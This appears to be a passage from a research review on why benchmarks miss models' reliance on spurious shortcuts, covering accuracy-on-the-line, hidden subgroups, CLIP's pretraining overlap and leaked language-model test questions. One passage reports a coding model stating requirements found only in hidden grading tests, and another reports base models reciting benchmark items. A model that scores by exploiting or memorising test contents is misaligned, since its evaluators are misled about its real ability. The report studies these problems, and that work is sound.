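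Ye, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model on a separate set of questions. Its accuracy on SpuriVerse was 50.2% with the answer options in their original order, but 40.2% after they shuffled the options. The model without fine-tuning scored about 40% both times, so almost all of the apparent gain from fine-tuning came from the position of the answers.

Position can't explain all of Yang and colleagues' gains, since always answering B would score well below 80%. The models may also have learned to avoid the obvious answer, which is usually wrong in the shortcut examples. That habit would also transfer to unseen correlations, and it would lower accuracy on ordinary questions. Repeating the experiment with shuffled options, and with pictures in which the obvious answer is right, would help separate these explanations.

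VISTA, a system built by Ye, Li and colleagues, provides better evidence because it never trained on SpuriVerse. In VISTA, a language model that can't see the picture sends short factual questions to a vision model and infers the answer from the replies. The vision model is instructed to refuse questions that call for interpretation. After training on 641 questions from other datasets, VISTA scored 53.8% on the shuffled SpuriVerse questions with Qwen as its vision model. Qwen scored 47.4% when it reasoned step by step on its own, and 44.5% after training directly on the same 641 questions. So resistance to unseen shortcuts can improve without practice on the benchmark, though human judges who examined VISTA's reasoning on 30 of the questions found that it had relied on the misleading feature in seven.

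## Why benchmarks can miss these failures

A test can expose a shortcut only if it includes enough cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so many archived X-rays of collapsed lungs show a tube. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes a model that learned to use the tube as a clue. If tubes accompany collapsed lungs at every hospital, such a model can do well at all of them and still miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients.

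A benchmark may miss this kind of failure because the shortcut still works after the shift it tests, because its average score hides the people who are harmed, or because its test data contain the same shortcuts as the training data. There is evidence for all three, but some of it is weaker than the headline figures suggest.

### Shifts that leave the shortcut working

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks don't include harmful changes in spurious correlations. In their view, this is why ordinary training (ERM) does best on these benchmarks, and why models with higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy also have higher out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, even though spurious correlations should hurt models on new data. They call such a benchmark misspecified, meaning that a model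 can use every correlation in the training data and still generalize well.

They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. An earlier paper by three of the same researchers, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes one such condition, which is that the spurious correlation must reverse or its signal become weak enough relative to its noise.

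The two-feature model of cell shape and stain gives a concrete version. Let $a$ be the strength of the link between stain and label at the new hospital, and $s$ the standard deviation of the noise in the stain, with both equal to 1 in training. A classifier that weights the two features equally does worse than one that ignores the stain only if

$$a < \sqrt{1 + s^2} - 1.$$

A reversed link always meets this condition. If the noise is unchanged, a weakened link meets it only below 0.414. If the link keeps its strength, the noise has to grow by a factor of more than 1.7. A benchmark can therefore include a real change in the stain and still give higher scores to models that rely on the stain.

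Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited datasets from DomainBed and WILDS and found that most still show accuracy on the line and so fail this standard. *Spawrious* (2023) sorts some of the same datasets by their design and reaches a similar conclusion. It finds explicit spurious correlations in Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA, but not in the other DomainBed datasets or the WILDS satellite images. The satellite test images come from later years, which makes them harder to classify but doesn't reverse the links between region and land use that a model may have learned.

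Results are very different when researchers reverse a strong shortcut. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial spurious correlations to clinical data and flipped them in the test environment. ERM did worse than chance when the correlations were strongest. Methods designed for new domains significantly outperformed ERM only in these extreme cases, and they still did much worse than ERM did without the added correlation.

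However, a line doesn't prove that a shift left the shortcut intact. Suppose every model in a comparison gives the stain the same weight as cell shape, and the models differ only in how accurately they measure cell shape. If the link between stain and label reverses, a model with 92.1% ID accuracy falls to 50.0%, and one with 98.3% falls to 76.0%. On probit axes, the models lie exactly on a rising line with slope 1, even though the shift has broken the shortcut they all use. The large drop in accuracy would be a warning, but someone who checked only how well the line fits would miss the problem.

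A benchmark's result can also depend on which models are tested. On the fifth hospital's tumour data, Miller and colleagues found an $R^2$ of only 0.40, but a later study of 944 models, described below, found a correlation of 0.80, or an $R^2$ of 0.64.

The absence of a line doesn't necessarily make a benchmark good, since a test set made from very few original photographs can also lack one. Stanford HAI reports that Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues advise researchers to prioritize benchmarks without a line. Anyone who follows this advice should check that the line is missing because a shortcut failed, not because the test set is small or repetitive.

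They also recommend looking for natural interventions, which change the data without any researcher deciding how. A pandemic, for example, changes who gets a chest X-ray and why, which may break associations that had held for years. They also advise against averaging results across datasets, and recommend choosing models by tests that reflect the intended use.

### Groups hidden in an average

Even if accuracy on a whole shifted test set rises linearly with ID accuracy, accuracy on part of that set may fall as ID accuracy rises. Suppose model A has higher ID accuracy than model B, and both are tested at a new hospital. For one group, which makes up three quarters of the patients, A is right 70% of the time and B 72%. For the remaining patients, A is right 90% of the time and B 70%. A's overall accuracy is therefore higher, at 75% compared with 71.5%, although B is more accurate for the larger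 group.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, built a search method called OODSelect to find such groups. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset, with a wide range of architectures and settings, and recorded which OOD examples each model got right. The method then looks for a set of $S$ examples on which the models with higher ID accuracy do worse:

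$$\min_{\mathbf{s}}\ \text{corr}\left(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\ \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}^{\mathbf{s}}\right) \quad \text{with } \sum_j s_j = S.$$

Here $s_j$ is 1 if the set includes example $j$ and 0 otherwise, and the correlation is taken across models, using their probit-transformed accuracies. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so the researchers let each $s_j$ take any value between 0 and 1, penalize deviations from the target size, and improve the selection by gradient descent.

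The next table shows the largest sets they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The last column gives each set's rank correlation, which is less sensitive to a few unusual models.

| OOD test data | Correlation on all examples | Largest reversed set | Share of examples | Correlation on that set | Rank correlation on that set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital | 0.85 | 55,000 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
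| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 0.98 | 25,000 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, fifth hospital | 0.80 | 60,000 | 41% | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS, one photo collection | 0.95 | 800 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, fourth hospital | 0.99 | 35,000 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita, new camera trap | 0.89 | 1,500 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS, sketches | 0.81 | 250 | 6% | −0.30 | 0.35 |

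The full test sets all have strong positive correlations, so anyone looking only at overall accuracy would conclude that models with higher ID accuracy also do better on the new data. The X-ray result is the most striking, because the search found a falling trend on more than three quarters of the images. The results for the sketches and the fifth hospital are much less convincing because their rank correlations are positive, which suggests that a minority of unusual models produced the negative figures. The conclusions for these two sets change when rank correlation is used, although Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues say that theirs don't.

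These percentages are also easy to misread. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". This could happen, but with a correlation of −0.46 across models, the best model could easily still do well on the X-ray set. The correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy anyone loses by choosing the better ID model.

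Nor does a falling trend on a set mean that each example in it has one. On ordinary accuracy, the covariance for a set is the average of the covariances for its examples:

$$\text{Cov}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}, \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}^{\mathbf{s}}) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{j:\,s_j = 1} \text{Cov}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}, Z_j),$$

where $Z_j$ is 1 for models that get example $j$ right and 0 for the rest. A search for the largest set can therefore keep adding ordinary examples until they cancel out the reversed ones. For instance, suppose 20 examples out of 100 have a covariance of −2, 40 have +0.5 and 40 have +3, in arbitrary units. The largest set with a negative total contains 66 examples, of which only 20 are reversed. The 77% of X-rays may likewise include many on which better models do better. Probit scaling changes the exact sums but not this possibility.

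### Would any search find reversed groups?

With tens of thousands of examples to choose from, a search could find a reversed set, on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse, by luck. If 1,080 models guessed at random on 20,000 examples, about half the examples would have a slightly negative correlation with ID accuracy by chance, typically around −0.02. Averaging over those 10,000 examples would cancel most of the noise while the chance correlations added up, so the models' average accuracy on them would have a correlation of about −0.92 with ID accuracy. But on a new group of models, the expected correlation would be zero.

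Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues guard against this by splitting the models. They use 60% to choose the examples, 20% to choose the search settings and 20% to measure the correlations in the table, so luck with particular models can't explain the results. In a stricter version, the test models come from different architecture families than those used in the search, such as transformers instead of convolutional networks. This weakened the correlations, but the researchers report that it didn't change their conclusions.

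Random sets of the same size as the sets OODSelect chose generally kept the positive correlation of the full data. Sets of the images least like the training images, as measured by CLIP, often had positive correlations too and never showed the reversals that OODSelect found. Unfamiliarity alone therefore doesn't seem to produce the reversals.

Wrong labels are harder to rule out. In a two-class task, a model that classifies 90% of images correctly will match only 10% of the labels on similar images that are mislabelled, while a model that classifies 80% correctly will match 20%. Mislabelled images therefore produce a falling line without any shortcut, even on new models. To check whether their method was only finding difficult or mislabelled examples, the researchers measured the correlation on the examples that models most often got wrong. It was usually near zero, but examples that every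 model gets wrong have no variation to correlate, which pushes the result towards zero. Some of the larger sets of hard examples did have negative correlations, such as −0.44 for 7,500 chest X-rays.

Another of their results suggests that the selected photographs were not mostly mislabelled. They tested vision-language models without training them on any of these datasets, and the models' accuracy on the training domains correlated with their accuracy on the selected examples at between 0.62 and 1.00. If most of the labels were wrong, the better vision-language models should have done worse on these examples too. The researchers warn against taking this as evidence that these models resist shortcuts, because both sets of images may be out-of-distribution for them, or they may have seen both during pretraining.

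It is still unclear whether the examples in a selected set have anything in common. The researchers searched separately for each set size and found that smaller and larger sets shared more examples than random selections would. This suggests that the search tends to find the same examples, but not that those examples form a meaningful group.

The chest X-rays come with patient records, which allow a better check. The selected set differed significantly from the full data in sex, race and the presence of medical devices. A label for certain pleural conditions (which affect the lining of the lungs) applied to 68% of the selected images, compared with 61% of all images. The share of X-rays with no abnormal finding barely changed, from 38% to 39%, so a different mix of labels doesn't explain the reversal. These differences are fairly small, though, and with so many images even small ones can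 be statistically significant.

Other datasets have little or no such information. In Terra Incognita, the selected pictures included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while those left out included bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight. This would make sense if the models had relied on daylight. The researchers also asked AI models to describe what set the selected images apart, but the answers were less helpful. For VLCS, which has photographs of things like cars and chairs, one answer was "x-ray or radiographic". The researchers call these descriptions inconsistent and note that people may be unable to see or name many of the features that models use.

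A stronger test would define a suspected group by a rule, such as "infrared photographs", and check whether models that do better in-distribution also do worse on new images that fit the rule. Without such a rule, a hospital can't tell in advance which of its patients belong to the group where the trend reverses. OODSelect is strong evidence that a single line can hide opposite trends, but weaker evidence about what causes them or how many people they affect.

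### Test sets that share the training set's shortcuts

Models that answer questions about a text allow a more direct check, because researchers already know some of the shortcuts they use. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus et al., 2025) ranked ten of these models by their OOD scores and by how much they relied on five known shortcuts, then compared the rankings. All ten were trained on SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers are phrases in an accompanying passage. Five were among the most downloaded models of this kind, and the researchers trained the other five.

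One shortcut is to answer a "who" question with the first person named in the passage. Another is to choose a phrase near words from the question. For each shortcut, the researchers divided SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut answers correctly and those it doesn't. A model's reliance on a shortcut is the relative drop in its accuracy from the first group to the second. For example, a model that scores 90% where the shortcut works and 81% where it fails has a reliance of 10%.

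The table gives Kendall's $\tau$ between the models' ranking on each dataset and their ranking by average reliance on shortcuts, with the least reliant model first. It also gives the average reliance of a new model trained on each dataset and tested for shortcuts on SQuAD.

| Dataset | $\tau$ with the shortcut ranking | Pairs of models in the same order | Reliance after training on it |
|---|---|---|---|
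| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 91% | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 88% | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 88% | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (ID) | 0.70 | 85% | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 63% | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 55% | 3.2% |

Three of the OOD datasets tracked reliance on shortcuts well, but hardly better than ordinary test data did. Ten models make 45 pairs, so the difference between TriviaQA and SQuAD amounts to two or three pairs. NaturalQuestions did little better than chance. T5-Large scored highest on both NaturalQuestions and NewsQA, although its average reliance was 4.65%, compared with 3.61% for the least reliant model, a version of ELECTRA-Large that tied for the highest score on SQuAD. Someone who chose a model by its NaturalQuestions score instead of its SQuAD score would have made a worse choice.

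Benchmarks may miss these failures partly because datasets share shortcuts. The models trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA relied on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as much as the model trained on SQuAD did, which suggests that the same shortcuts work in those datasets too. If so, a model can get a good OOD score by using them. However, questions that a shortcut can't answer may also be harder for other reasons, and a model trained on different data may struggle more with them, so the drop in accuracy on these questions doesn't measure reliance alone.

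Shared shortcuts can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on TriviaQA relied on shortcuts far more than models trained on SQuAD, yet TriviaQA was the best dataset for detecting that reliance. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that format matters. SearchQA's passages contain markers between sections, and NaturalQuestions' passages contain references, so scores on these datasets may mostly reflect how well a model handles these features.

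*Think Twice* (2023), an earlier study whose method they followed, found that some methods designed to remove biases raised models' scores on out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets without reducing the models' reliance on known shortcuts. This is a clearer case of a misleading record, because a developer who saw only the higher scores would have thought the method had worked. Both studies cover only question answering and shortcuts that researchers had already identified, so they provide little evidence of how common the problem is elsewhere.

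### The case for benchmarks from real applications

One objection is that WILDS and several other benchmarks use data from real applications, so if shortcuts rarely reverse there, they may rarely reverse in practice. A test designed to break a shortcut can show that a model would fail in that case, but not how often the case arises. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a version of this view, which they associate with Wenzel and colleagues, that a correlation isn't really spurious if it keeps helping on new data overall.

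A good deal of evidence supports the reply. Among the measures that Wenzel and colleagues compared, classification error was the best predictor of OOD error on every task. Other measures were less consistent. For example, a larger difference in a model's behaviour between groups went with higher OOD error on some tasks and lower error on others. *When Shift Happens* (2025) notes that ordinary methods consistently match or beat those designed for shifts on real tabular data. It links this to the inputs in such data being mostly causes of the outcome, which would leave less room for misleading correlations.

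*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues more narrowly that ImageNet scores are still useful for ranking models even though they don't carry over to other image collections.

Removing shortcuts from a test may not change the ranking of models much, either. TruthfulQA tests whether language models prefer true answers to common misconceptions, but superficial features of the wording can give some answers away. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) cut the benchmark from 790 pairs of answers to 476 to reduce this problem. The rankings of 14 models before and after the cut had a correlation of 0.915. Random cuts of the same size, which also tend to preserve the ranking, gave an average correlation of 0.961. The small difference suggests that the surface features had little effect on which models ranked higher.

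The strength of the reply depends on how closely these benchmarks resemble the shifts that models will meet. The shifts in WILDS were chosen partly because they lower accuracy, and the line often holds even on them. This gives the reply only limited support, because a shift can lower every model's accuracy without reversing a shortcut, so a benchmark of harmful shifts may still include few reversals.

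Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues add that some misleading associations, such as those between gender and occupation, are so widespread that they will appear in both the training and the test data. A model that relies on them will score well on average on every benchmark while making more mistakes about people who don't fit the pattern.

Benchmarks made from real data can also differ from the cases a model sees in use. Suppose that 80% of archived X-rays of collapsed lungs show a chest tube, placed as treatment, and that a model detects 95% of the cases with a tube and 40% of those without. It will find 84% of collapsed lungs in the archive of any hospital with the same mix. If doctors then use the model to find patients who still need treatment, almost none of those patients will have a tube, and the model will detect about 40% of them. Testing on archives from ten more hospitals with the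 same mix would still give 84%, but testing on X-rays taken before treatment would reveal the problem at the first hospital.

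## When the past shift was already in the training data

Whether a test involves a shift depends on the model's training data. Sketches are new to a network trained only on photographs, but not to one trained on hundreds of millions of web images, many of them drawings. If the second network does well on sketches, that is good evidence that it can handle sketches, but only weak evidence for styles absent from its training data.

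### CLIP's results on sketches

The best-studied case is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match 400 million web images with their captions. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with the names of the possible classes, so it needs no labelled examples of the task. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, tested it on seven natural shifts, including sketches and the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R. ImageNet-trained networks lose a lot of accuracy on such images. CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on the shifted images by up to 75%, and the paper cited this as a sign that broad pretraining makes systems more robust.

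The same paper reports that CLIP scored only 88% on MNIST's handwritten digits, less than a simple logistic regression on the raw pixels. The researchers searched CLIP's training data and found almost no images like these digits. They concluded that CLIP does little to fix the underlying brittleness of deep learning, and that it is "naive" to hope a large and varied training set will make all future data in-distribution.

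CLIP also became less robust when it was adapted to ImageNet. Training a classifier on CLIP's features with ImageNet's labels raised its ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, but slightly lowered average accuracy on the seven shifts. A supplier that adapts CLIP to its own data therefore can't assume that CLIP's original record still applies.

### Which part of the training mattered

CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways, including its captions, training objective and data. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested these differences one at a time. They found the original Flickr text for 463,622 of ImageNet's training photographs, then trained some networks on the photographs with this text and others on the same photographs with ordinary labels. On most of the shifts, both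 kinds of network fell on roughly the same line, far below CLIP, so captions alone don't produce effective robustness.

They also ran the reverse experiment, using 15 million varied photographs from Flickr. A CLIP model trained on these images and their captions scored 37.9% on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on the shifted test sets. A network trained first on the images alone and then on crude labels, made by searching the captions for class names, scored 35.7% and 18.8%. Both were more robust than ImageNet-trained networks. Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution accounts for nearly all of CLIP's robustness. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) likewise found that CLIP models are robust to these shifts when trained on broad web data but not when trained on captioned ImageNet photographs.

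This leaves two explanations with very different implications for the next shift. Varied data might teach a model features that work in styles it hasn't seen, or the training data might already include the test styles.

### Removing similar images, then a whole style

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, began with the most obvious form of overlap, near duplicates of test images in the training data. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so they used LAION, a public collection of web images and captions. About 3% of the test images in ImageNet-Sketch had near duplicates in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. They then removed the LAION images, about 8.3 million, that were more similar to a test sketch than any image in ImageNet was, and retrained CLIP from scratch.

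Accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, and the same procedure for ImageNet-R lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. An ImageNet-trained network with the same ordinary accuracy would be expected to score about 14% on the sketches, so close copies explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

However, removing sketches that resemble the test images leaves many other sketches in the training data. A model could still learn what drawings look like from a sketch of a cat and apply that to a sketch of a dog. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) found that at least 6.4% of the images in the most heavily pruned 2023 training set were still renditions, such as drawings, paintings and graphics.

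They therefore tried to remove the whole style. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used most of these to train classifiers that sorted the rest. They set the threshold so that 98% of the images a classifier put in a category belonged there. This gave them 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also removed misfiled images from the test sets, some of which contained many. They trained CLIP on different collections of 57 million images.

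| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0 | 39.6 |

The model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained on the random sample, but slightly more accurate on natural images. The ratio was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so more photographs did not make up for the missing style. The second row also makes it unlikely that the first model did badly only because its data lacked the ambiguous images found in the random sample.

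This is strong evidence that exposure to renditions explains much of CLIP's success on them, but it is less informative about the other shifts. The model trained only on natural images was about as robust as ordinary CLIP on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which consist mainly of photographs. Varied photographs may have taught it features that carry over to new ones, but the web collection may also include the angles and backgrounds in those tests. The experiment removed only one style, so it can't separate these explanations.

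CLIP's advantage is also narrower than its record on natural shifts suggests. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP generally did no better than standard models on the parts of the benchmark without natural shifts.

### Pretraining and domain generalization benchmarks

ImageNet pretraining causes the same problem in DomainBed. Yu measured how much it matters by comparing training only a pretrained network's final layer on the new task, which keeps all the pretrained features, with retraining the whole network.

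On OfficeHome, training only the final layer gave 67.9% accuracy on new domains, against 65.5% for retraining the whole network. Most of that accuracy came from the pretrained features, and further training on the other domains made them slightly worse. On PACS, the two approaches were about equal when the new domain was photographs, at 97.7% and 97.4%. When the new domain was sketches, which are unlike most of ImageNet, training only the final layer scored 45.9% and retraining the whole network scored 77.1%. Retraining the whole network also did better on OfficeHome when the pretraining used ImageNet's images without their labels, which suggests the labels are an important part of the leak.

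Yu then re-ranked ten training methods under a new protocol. It used pretraining without labels and, where the dataset had enough domains, more than one test domain for each trained network. The table shows six of the methods.

| Method | Rank with standard pretraining | Rank with label-free pretraining, ResNet-50 | Rank with label-free pretraining, ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CORAL | 2 | 3 | 3 |
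| Fishr | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| SagNet | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| ERM | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| RSC | 7 | 2 | 2 |

Fishr and SagNet beat ordinary training (ERM) under the old protocol but not the new one, and RSC did the opposite. Anyone who chose Fishr for its record may have chosen a method good at preserving ImageNet's features, which would help with photographs of household objects but perhaps not with tissue slides.

Some of the changes in ranking are probably noise, since the methods ranked second to seventh with ViT-B are within 0.4 points of each other. Yu also compared each ranking with one from networks trained without pretraining. The rank correlation was 0.26 for standard pretraining and about 0.6 for both label-free versions. With ten methods, a correlation must reach about 0.65 to differ significantly from zero, so this supports the new protocol only weakly. SWAD's first place is easier to trust because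 it held under all the protocols.

Newer methods often start from CLIP. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, measured how closely CLIP associated each DomainBed test image with its correct label before any further training. After training on other domains, accuracy was nearly perfect for images with a strong association but could be close to zero for those with a weak one. An image's resemblance to something in the pretraining data was a much weaker predictor of accuracy. So knowing that a domain was in the pretraining data may not be enough to predict accuracy on it, because the model may not have learned it well.

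Recent methods did extremely well on the images with strong associations but no better than older ones on the rest. This comparison is harsh, though, because the images with weak associations are roughly those that CLIP would have got wrong anyway, and probably include some that are ambiguous or mislabelled.

### Building harder tests for CLIP

Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, argue that standard benchmarks are too easy for models like CLIP. They found that the domains within each benchmark tend to lie close together. As a harder test, they fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and measured how far 33 other datasets were from ImageNet, using both the images and the class names. The further away a dataset was, the less fine-tuning helped, with a correlation of −0.76.

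The score measures distance from ImageNet, not from CLIP's original training data, so a distant dataset could still be well represented there. Most of the score's predictive power also came from the class names. The correlation was −0.61 with class names alone and −0.10 with images alone, so the score may reflect unfamiliar categories more than unfamiliar styles.

In their second test, they tried to remove CLIP's knowledge of DomainNet, a collection of photographs and artwork. They trained CLIP to make its internal features for DomainNet images indistinguishable from those for random noise, while continuing its normal training on other captioned images. Its accuracy on DomainNet's sketches was 45.5%, compared with 57.2% for a model that had only the normal training. Its average accuracy on the 33 other datasets was also lower, at 45.5% compared with 49.7%, so the forgetting was not very selective.

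Son and colleagues then fine-tuned this altered model on ImageNet in several ways. MIRO, a method that keeps a network close to its pretrained features, did better than ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet (74.1% against 69.8%) but worse on ImageNet-R (33.2% against 52.6%). A method that relies on pretrained features may therefore have a good record only as long as those features suit the new domain. Making CLIP forget a domain takes much less compute than retraining it without a style, but it approximates a model that never saw the domain less closely.

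### Leaked and altered language tests

A language model's training data may include the test questions themselves. A model that has seen a question with its answer can get it right without being able to answer a similar one. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) checked 513 questions from MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, and judged 13.8% to be contaminated. They estimated that the contamination raised scores by about 3 to 5 percentage points, depending on the subject. But when they hid parts of questions and asked six leading models to fill them in, 72.5% of the questions produced signs of memorization, so estimates of contamination depend heavily on the method.

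The most direct evidence comes from models that recite test questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four base models (pretrained but not yet tuned to follow instructions) questions from 20 benchmarks and let them keep generating text after answering. Some models then produced other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced a typo from HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The last column of the table gives each model's average score after the researchers marked every recited item wrong.

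| Base model | HumanEval problems recited | Average score | Adjusted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last, so its original lead is poor evidence that it would do best on new problems. The drop doesn't prove that ERNIE is the weakest of the four, because it might have solved many of the recited problems without having seen them. The adjustment also misses any leaked question that a model remembers but doesn't recite word for word.

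Changing a known test is another way to look for this. MaxxBench alters the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from an existing benchmark, DeepSWE. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the altered ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Part of this may be because the altered tasks are harder. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends comparing scores on a public test with scores on unpublished tasks of matched difficulty:

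$$\text{gap}(m) = \text{score}(m, \text{public}) - \text{score}(m, \text{matched}).$$

Extra difficulty should lower every model's score by roughly the same amount, so a gap is most suspicious when it is much larger for one model than for others. The two gaps here, 13.3 and 15.8 points, could mean that both models had overfitted to the original tasks or that the altered versions are harder. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes an earlier comparison of 20 models in which the new questions had passed four statistical checks of similarity to the public ones, yet some models still scored up to 16 points higher on the public version.

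Results from Kimi K3.1 Pro give a more specific reason for concern. While solving 9 of 63 Terminal-Bench tasks, the model stated requirements that appeared only in the hidden grading tests. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, did this on 1 of 63. In one case, when prompted to list its instructions for a choral-harmony task, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. It could have guessed these, since standard vocal ranges are textbook knowledge, but guessing is a less likely explanation for the increase from one model to the next.

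Models don't always score higher on public questions than on private ones. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests knowledge of Australian clinical policy, has 30 public questions and 112 private ones. The 28 models it tested averaged 68.3% on the public questions and 72.0% on the private ones. *AusClinBench* cautions that this comparison isn't a test of contamination, which would need a canary string (a unique marker published with the questions) or a published hash (a digital fingerprint) of the private set.

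Newly written questions seem to help. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could guess hidden parts of its new questions much less often than hidden parts of existing benchmarks. Rewording old questions is less reliable, because a model that has memorized an answer may still give it when the question is reworded, which keeps its score high on both versions. *CleanScore* (2026), which compares scores on public questions and independently written versions, warns that finding no difference limits how much the public wording could be inflating a score, but is much weaker evidence about contamination overall.

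### The case for broad coverage

If a developer can train on nearly every style that users will send, the model doesn't need to generalize to unseen styles, and it may not matter why CLIP handles sketches. Training this broadly is a reasonable engineering strategy, and the evidence above partly supports it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that a model already trained on many photographs needed relatively few added renditions to do well on renditions, and that adding them didn't reduce its performance on photographs. Yu also recommends using the strongest available pretraining when the aim is high accuracy on the new domain rather than a fair comparison of methods.

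The strategy's value depends on how likely the next shift is to be covered. If that probability is $q$, the expected accuracy is

$$q A_{\text{covered}} + (1 - q) A_{\text{uncovered}}.$$

With the 39.6% and 17.8% from the table on renditions, for example, expected accuracy is 37.4% if $q$ is 0.9 but 28.7% if $q$ is 0.5. If every shift in the track record was covered, the record can be used to estimate accuracy on covered shifts but not on uncovered ones. The record is also not a good guide to $q$. Benchmark images and questions often come from the web, as pretraining data do, so the share of past tests that was covered may be much higher than the share of future uses that will be.

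For someone classifying product photographs or drawings, $q$ may well be close to 1. For a hospital, it could be much lower, because most tissue slides never reach the public web. In the original CLIP paper, CLIP's features did slightly worse than those of the best ImageNet-trained network on PatchCamelyon, a set of lymph-node images, and both did poorly. Coverage also helps less when the relation between inputs and answers changes, as it did between California and Puerto Rico.

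The argument doesn't justify relying on scores from leaked test questions. A model that has memorized 164 solutions has mainly learned those solutions, even though training on many kinds of programming problem may prepare a model well for new ones.

### What a developer would have to disclose

To read a track record correctly, a buyer needs to know which test examples were in the training data and how the developer looked for them. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* is a useful example of how to report this. It gives the overlap between CLIP's training data and 35 test datasets, along with CLIP's accuracy with and without the overlapping images. The median overlap was 2.2%, and removing the overlapping images never lowered accuracy on a dataset by more than 0.6 points. The paper also says that its duplicate detector may have missed some copies, and that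 the researchers repeatedly checked CLIP's results on full validation sets while developing it.

But that analysis looked only for duplicates, and a reader could easily have concluded that CLIP's results on sketches owed little to its training data. The developer would also need to estimate how much of the training data came from each domain in the record, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did for renditions. Better still, it could train a smaller model without one of those domains and report how far accuracy on that domain falls. This is expensive, but it would give an estimate of accuracy on a domain the training data doesn't cover, which the ordinary record lacks.

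For language models, the disclosure has to cover both pretraining and later tuning, since test questions can enter the training data at either stage. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls for developers to routinely publish decontamination reports and adjusted scores. Results on unpublished questions of similar difficulty should appear beside results on the public questions. *M-GATE* (2026) lists other safeguards, such as encrypting test data, continually updating tests, and getting model providers to guarantee that they will not train on the tests.

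A supplier that builds a product on someone else's base model may not have any of this information. It can still test on data created after the base model's training ended, which can't have been in the training set. But new slides from a scanner already represented in the training data would meet that condition, and a good result on them would be no evidence of how the model would perform on slides from a different scanner.

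## How many past shifts are needed, and for what confidence

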